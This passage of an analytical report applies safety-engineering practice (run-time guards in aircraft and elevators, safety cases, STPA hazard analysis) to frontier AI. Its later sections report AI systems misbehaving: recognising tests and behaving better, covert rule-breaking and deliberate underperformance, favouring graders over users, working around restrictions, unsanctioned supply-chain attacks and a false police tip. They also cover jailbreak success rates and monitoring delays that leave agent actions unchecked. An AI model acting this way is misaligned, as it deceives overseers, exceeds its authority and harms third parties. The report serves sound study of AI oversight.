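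Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted three times over the radio for him to recover. The system took over during the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had been falling at more than 900 feet per second, so the system could not have waited much longer.

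Acting early is also a problem, because fighter pilots often have good reason to fly low. One design rule listed by the US Air Force's Air Combat Command is that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. If it pulled up for no reason, pilots would be tempted to switch it off.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Before it was introduced, the US Air Force lost 34 F-16s in this kind of crash between 1992 and 2004, and 24 people died, according to DefenceTalk. The saves are good evidence that the system works when needed, but calculating its failure rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent. The count may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's page gives it alongside plans for 2020. A company executive gave the same figures, as a minimum, in December 2026, when NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские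 F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The US Navy is about to fit it to two more types, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week.

### ASTM F3269

In 2017, the American standards body ASTM published F3269, a standard practice for guards on uncrewed aircraft, and Collins based its taxiing guard on it. The standard covers "complex functions", which include machine learning. Cofer describes the goal as persuading the FAA that a well-built guard is enough to let manufacturers keep improving the complex function without recertifying the aircraft each time.

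ASTM (2021) allows run-time assurance to supplement assurance during design or replace it. Hobbs and colleagues would not go as far as replacing it, and the TaxiNet figures suggest that they are right to be cautious. A manufacturer that updates the network without limits could also make it worse, and the guard would then have to act more often than planned.

### Elevators that can be wrong without danger

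Elevators had this arrangement long before anyone called it run-time assurance. A dispatching program decides which car answers which call, and the safety chain cuts the power if a door opens, whatever the dispatcher commands. This makes dispatching a good place for machine learning, because a bad decision by a learned dispatcher means a longer wait. In the 1990s, the American researchers Crites and Barto trained a dispatcher by trial and error in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars, and it outperformed the conventional methods they compared it with.

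The separation still has a limit, because a bad dispatcher can cause the protective functions to be needed more often. Suppose one of these functions fails once in 10,000 demands. If an elevator needs it once a year, it fails about once in 10,000 years. If a faulty dispatcher orders the car to start before the doors have locked, and does this once a day, the function fails about once in 27 years. A thousand such elevators would have about 36 failures a year. Counting how often the safety chain intervenes would reveal the increase in demands early.

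Door sensing is less well protected. A camera with a learned model could keep the doors open for someone approaching with a pram, and a miss would be harmless if a conventional light curtain still reopened the doors and a limit on the closing force still applied. The safety chain would not help, because it only detects that the doors are closed, and they can close on a thin strap or a dog's lead. If a manufacturer removed the light curtain because the camera seemed better, passengers would rely on the learned model for that protection.

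Whether maintenance prediction is safe depends on how people use it. Elevator World describes elevators that report an imminent breakdown and book a mechanic. Such a system can only help when added to regular inspections, but it could be dangerous if it replaced them, because the guard falls back on the brake, and the safety chain does not check whether the brake will hold. In Tokyo in 2006, the chain correctly cut the power, but the worn brake let the car rise. A model trained on common faults might well have missed such a rare one.

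### Remote updates

If a safety device's program is stored in memory that can be written only once, a mechanic has to visit the elevator to change the program. Remote connections remove the need for a visit. Elevator World predicts that manufacturers will update elevators from a central location, sending new software and new settings based on machine-learning analysis. It also warns that the same connection exposes the elevator to attackers.

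An update to the dispatcher is harmless if it cannot affect the guard. If the connection that delivers updates can also change the guard's speed limit or reaction delay, one faulty update or stolen password can disable both the dispatcher and the guard. This is a common-cause failure, and it could affect every connected elevator at once. Europe's 2005 rules for safety software prevented this by forbidding remote changes to the code. Designers can keep the benefits of connectivity by letting the guard send data out but accept changes only from a mechanic on site.

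### AI inside the safety function

The standards are much less favorable to AI that performs a protective function itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above, and has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may depart from a recommendation if they justify it, and the entry predates modern neural networks.

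ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and AI separated well enough that it cannot affect it. A learned dispatcher belongs in the last group only if it cannot make the safety chain act more often. The report also sorts AI by whether existing safety standards are sufficient, additional measures can fill the gaps, or no known measures can. It offers only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, TS 22440, that is meant to set requirements.

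The EU's AI Act applies more directly to elevators than to aircraft, which it covers only through Article 108. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a listed product that must be assessed by an independent body, and the list includes elevators and their safety components. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned model that replaced a door switch would clearly be a safety component. A dispatcher behind an independent safety chain probably would not, so manufacturers have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the dispatcher separate from the safety chain. A maintenance model that replaced brake inspections would be harder to classify.

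Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules would apply to products such as elevators from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Where guards fail

Some tasks give a guard nothing simple to measure. If PilotEye misses a glider that has no transmitter, a guard could catch the mistake only by detecting the glider itself, so it would have to do the same job as PilotEye. General-purpose models have the same problem, because no instrument measures whether a paragraph of advice is harmful.

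Other systems lack a safe fallback. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but one that is about to land has to either continue or climb away, and either choice can be wrong. A guard can also cause an accident if its data are false. On Qantas flight 72, stall protection helped push the nose down because it received a false angle of attack. A more sensitive guard misses fewer dangers but makes more of these false interventions.

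Harm can also build up through steps that are each acceptable. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing guards focus on immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the drivable area, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves enough of the remaining budget to finish the mission. A delivery drone could avoid every obstacle and still take so many detours that its battery runs out before it reaches the next landing site. The guard can prevent this by reserving enough charge for the trip, because battery charge and distance are easy to measure. It cannot do the same for a maintenance model that cancels one brake inspection after another, because no instrument measures how much each cancellation reduces safety.

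## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A simple guard cannot evaluate a general-purpose model's answers, so the developer needs a safety case built on other kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes the safety case as a document that engineers keep up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

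### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim too broad to prove directly, such as "no elevator car in this building will move with its doors open". Engineers can break it into smaller claims: the switches detect an open door, the safety chain cuts the power, and the brake holds the car. This step needs a side-claim that the smaller claims cover everything that matters.

Engineers can also replace a claim that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. A mechanic cannot directly observe whether an elevator brake will hold next month, so he measures the thickness of its linings. This relies on the side-claim that a brake with thick linings works. That side-claim was false in Tokyo in 2006, when a brake could not close even though its linings were within the manufacturer's limit.

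A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false. For the elevator, one defeater is that a mechanic may leave a wire across the door switches, as apparently happened in New York. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want developers to refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers, and recommend that someone also write the opposing case.

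Small doubts add up in a long argument. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is only about 60 percent. If the claims are not independent, that probability could be as low as 50 percent.

AI researchers began adapting the method to general-purpose models in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a safety case that lists dangerous capabilities and gives evidence that the model has none of them. The sketch was meant only as an illustration.

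### An argument that a model cannot do serious cyber harm

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out such an argument in detail for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Some of them worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). They write that a developer can argue that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards (inability), that the safeguards prevent it (control), or that the model would behave well even though it could do the harm (trustworthiness). They chose inability because it is the simplest and developers mostly relied on it at the time.

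The top claim in Goemans and colleagues' safety case is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They did not attach a probability to "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical limit reliably. They divided attacks into familiar and new kinds. The developer cannot test for new kinds before release, so it has to promise to watch for them afterward and to withdraw the model quickly if necessary.

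For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one scenario, a technically minded person without security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer has to cover the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The next step is to replace the scenario with tasks that testers can score. Goemans and colleagues use security exercises in which the player has to find a hidden string of characters, so a program can immediately check whether the player has succeeded. To interpret the scores, testers need results from people of known skill on the same tasks. Suppose that the non-expert solves 10 percent of them with an internet search and a cybersecurity apprentice solves 35 percent. The claim holds if the non-expert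 reaches 18 percent with the model's help, but it fails at 40 percent because the model has then raised a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

Finally, the developer has to show that the testers brought out the model's full abilities. The testers may need to give it tools, try many instructions and train it further on similar tasks, since any of these can raise its score a lot.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
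|---|---|---|
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm may spread too fast, and the company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
| The scenarios are the right ones | Advice and review by outside experts | Some methods of attack are secret |
| The tasks predict real ability | Experiments with people of known skill | The developer may choose tasks the model does badly |
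| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the testing, outside review, extra training | Attackers may have better training data, or the model may hold back on purpose |

The second and third rows are the hardest to establish. Goemans and colleagues write that questions of completeness, such as whether anyone has identified all the relevant scenarios, are perhaps the core challenge for these safety cases. Aviation has the same difficulty with hazard analysis, but an autopilot has far fewer uses than a language model.

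### What the Astra results leave of the argument

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported tests of two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The network was the hardest AISI had built, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

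Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's test network in all 12 of its runs and that its predecessor did so in all 11. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are good reasons not to conclude that a member of the public could use the model to break into a real company.

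They do little to support the inability argument, which is about the model without safeguards, which is how AISI tested it. The lack of defenders and the head start matter more, but the template's limit is low. A developer would have to argue that a model able to break into a hardened network on its own could not raise a non-expert to the level of an apprentice. AISI tested the model working alone rather than helping a person, but Goemans and colleagues had also asked for tests of models working alone, because an attacker can build an automated agent on top of a model.

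It is also statistically easier to refute an inability claim than to support one. One success shows that a model can do something, and 12 successes in 12 attempts show with 95 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 78 percent of the time under the same conditions. Failures are much weaker evidence of inability. Sol's failures did not predict what its successor could do, so each new model needs its own argument.

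A developer whose model passes one capability limit could argue that it remains below a higher one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of Irregular's "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for Sol, while neither model solved any at the "Elite" level. But a model that fails at the elite level can still greatly help a beginner.

OpenAI had given up the inability argument for this model three months earlier. It first announced that it could not rule out what it calls the Critical level of cyber capability. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's case for releasing the model rests on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, which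 correspond respectively to the control and trustworthiness arguments.

Such a case needs different evidence. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If an attacker made ten attempts and the outcomes were independent, at least one would get past the refusals with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

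The attempts are not really independent. OpenAI also has further layers, including stricter limits for suspicious accounts and programs that detect misuse. How much protection those layers add depends on whether a request that gets past the model also tends to get past the detectors, which is again the problem of common-cause failure.

The inability template is still useful for weaker models and for other dangers, but it works only until a model acquires the dangerous ability. A developer needs to have the next argument ready before then.

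### What Bloomfield and Rushby find missing

Bloomfield and Rushby compared AI companies' and governments' safety frameworks with the eight steps of traditional safety engineering. They found no framework that dealt with identifying hazards, setting explicit requirements for reducing them, or designing the system so that one component makes up for another's weakness. The frameworks relied on methods such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on adjusting the model when they succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the model serves as its own protection even though nobody fully trusts it.

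Bloomfield and Rushby make an exception for "guaranteed safe" AI, a proposal with three parts. A world model describes the surroundings, a formal specification states what counts as safe, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification. These correspond to steps 1, 4 and 7. The proposal omits, or at best implies, hazard analysis, validation and the overall safety case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. Without those steps, a verifier could have proved MCAS safe in a world model where pilots always react within four seconds.

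The audit also criticises the commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul for focusing on extreme harm by malicious users. Bloomfield and Rushby want companies to analyse ordinary uses as well, because a minor risk can become intolerable when a model repeats it on a vast scale. For extreme events, they suggest borrowing from nuclear engineers, who design a reactor to withstand a stated worst case, such as the largest credible tsunami. They admit that it may be hard to list enough worst cases for AI.

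Part of the early 2025 audit no longer applies to every company. OpenAI now runs programs that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop a task that looks unauthorised, so the company no longer relies on the model as its only safeguard. Its September report names two routes to serious cyber harm, which are malicious users and the model acting without authorisation. The report does not explain how the company knows that these are the only two, which a hazard analysis would have to show.

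### Hazard analysis with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, is a hazard analysis method for systems in which accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask how it could be dangerous, for example by coming too late, and then look for possible causes.

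*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted the method to AI and found that it can reveal sources of harm in both development and operation. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) turned the method into a set of prompts that help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI system. They considered only a simple system with a single controller, and did not try to solve the problem of giving a model the right goals.

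Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) report the most concrete results in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They combined STPA with two related methods to analyse an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code for the company's own systems. They based the company's safeguards on public documents, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In one STPA scenario, the safety team correctly recognises the danger but orders the agent shut down too late, because the warning waits in a queue or approval takes time. Carlucci and colleagues mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, in which an agent that takes one action every five seconds would complete 360 actions. Even a working stop button might then be used too late to prevent harm, much like an elevator safety function that reacts after the accident.

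A second method checks published safety frameworks for gaps. The frameworks describe the technical safeguards in some detail but are vague about who is in charge. For four tasks, Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone named as responsible:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks
- pausing or restricting a model
- reporting incidents

The documents named someone who may extend a model's use before an audit is complete, but nobody who may restrict it. The companies may well have someone with that authority without saying so. OpenAI, for instance, paused some of its training for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident, so somebody there evidently had it.

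The third method is to look for gradual decline in the safeguards. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, reviewers have more code to read, and engineers remove alarms that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable on its own, but they all come from the same pressure to work faster, and together they weaken the safeguards. A model upgrade can also weaken them overnight if the monitoring was tuned to the previous model. The agent also writes tests and documentation, so people may slowly come to judge its later work by its own habits.

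Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any company has these problems, only that they are possible. They did not rank the dangers by likelihood, because that would require operating data that only the companies have. They also used language models to suggest scenarios, which may have influenced what they looked for. None of these problems would show up in a test of the model alone. These problems resemble what went wrong with the elevator in Tokyo, where a poor handover between maintenance firms mattered as much as the brake's design.

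### The dispute over specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued on Twitter in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices was "one of the dumbest mistakes" that AI safety researchers had made. In 2022 he called for hundreds of pages of documentation stating how an AI system should behave in each application and how much error is acceptable.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had worked alongside engineers building spacecraft sensors and missile guidance, replied in February 2026 with *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He writes that his colleagues' methods worked because the engineers knew exactly what a device had to do and in what environment, and understood it well enough to predict test results numerically. For example, a sensor might have to report one quantity every few milliseconds with no more than a stated error.

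Byrnes then imagines an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. The system would be valuable because it would do things nobody foresaw, so nobody could write down in advance what it should do.

Byrnes does not conclude that such systems can do without the rigour. His former colleagues could test a sensor for heat and radiation, but they could not try it inside the Sun's outer atmosphere before the mission, and it had to work there the first time. He thinks the same will be true of AI systems powerful enough to take control irreversibly. He suspects that a specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, and says nobody knows how to write or test such a specification.

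One response is to specify only what must not happen. A commenter on Byrnes's essay recommends Leveson's methods because they begin with unwanted outcomes and the states that could lead to them. Elevator codes support the idea. The safety chain only keeps a car from moving when, for example, a door is open, and contains no rule about which floor the car should visit.

Byrnes had anticipated this. He argued that if an AI follows the letter of a list of prohibitions, a clever system will find loopholes however long the list is, and if it follows the spirit, one instruction not to do bad things is as good as 300 pages. The first half of his argument is stronger than the second, because a list can help people even if the AI does not need it. Testers can check specific prohibitions one by one, and engineers can enforce some of them from outside. For example, a network can block an agent's internet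 access even if the agent tries to connect, but engineers cannot enforce a ban on deception this way.

Another commenter would aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes answers that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Narrow reliability is useful when the conditions of use resemble those of the test. The limit on future failures that can be inferred from a test with no failures also depends on that resemblance.

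A third commenter suggests using many copies of a model, so that if 99.9 percent of them behave well, they can restrain the rest. This works only if the copies misbehave at different times. But copies of one model share its flaws, just as the three flight computers on Qantas flight 72 shared a flaw.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. As another commenter points out, AI companies already write long and growing specifications for how their chatbots should respond to things like medical questions or requests for weapons. That is close to what Achiam wanted, and it suits products whose uses people can at least sort into types. Byrnes's objection is stronger for systems with more freedom. A specification of any length still needs validation, since MCAS was unsafe even though its detailed requirements were clear.

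### When a model can recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it, and may then behave better than it would in normal use. Flight software does not behave better during inspections. The software in Volkswagen's diesel engines did detect emissions tests, but engineers had written it to do that.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

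Models also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. A year earlier, Goemans and colleagues had called deliberate underperformance hypothetical and thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

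Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks. In tests, it misbehaves at the same rate, but only when it fails to recognise the test, which happens one time in a hundred. It therefore misbehaves in one test in 10,000. A developer who runs 3,000 tests has a 74 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and would then conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The rate in real use is ten times that limit, and running more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

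Training can also teach a model to favor its grader over its users. In reinforcement learning, the grader is the person or program that supplies the score the model learns from. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. Such a model can do well on every graded test because it has learned what graders reward, which is not necessarily what its users need.

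*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by a former ExxonMobil engineer, applies an old distinction between evident and hidden failures to AI. A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare can stay hidden until the driver needs it. Tests that tempt a model to cheat can make bad behaviour evident. If developers then train the model to pass those tests, they may remove the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. MIRI campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, but the point about hidden failures does not depend on that position.

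OpenAI built one such test after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Four weeks later, AISI published a different result. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that many programs depend on, in 29.2 percent of AISI's simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). No real systems were involved. AISI found the behaviour more often in GPT-6 Astra than in earlier OpenAI models.

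Both results can be right because the tests differed. OpenAI had modelled its test on a known incident, so Astra may have improved on that kind of temptation and little else. Astra may also have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. The published figures are not enough to establish whether either explanation is correct, but they are a good reason to have someone other than the developer design some of the tests.

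### Reports, incidents and auditors

An AI company's safety report somewhat resembles a safety case, but the company chooses the tests, runs most of them, sets the limit and decides whether the model has met it. Boeing's employees also did much of this for the 737 MAX, but they acted on behalf of an agency that could refuse a certificate. OpenAI's September report concludes that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and gives no probability. The engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. For comparison, he cites NASA's limit for crewed missions, a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. A published estimate for AI might be badly wrong, but outsiders could at least ask how the company reached it.

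The companies do report some incidents. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which supports Byrnes's worry about loopholes. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

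In one of these cases, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam, but said it was unacceptable that the incident took two months to detect and report. By contrast, regulators ordered a fix for the whole fleet within a month of the JetBlue incident in 2025.

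Government testers can cause incidents too. AISI reported in August that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most of the work around the end of September.

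Anthropic and AISI deserve credit for publishing, but each investigated itself, whereas the NTSB and the ATSB do not build or operate the aircraft they investigate. A short list of incidents may also mean only that nobody noticed or reported the rest, as with elevator accidents.

Outside auditors could help with this. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before there are settled standards to check against.

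Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving auditors data on whether safeguards still work, as well as a list of them. Useful figures include the time between an alarm and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Companies could publish summaries and show the full data only to the auditor, because details of the monitoring would help anyone trying to evade it.
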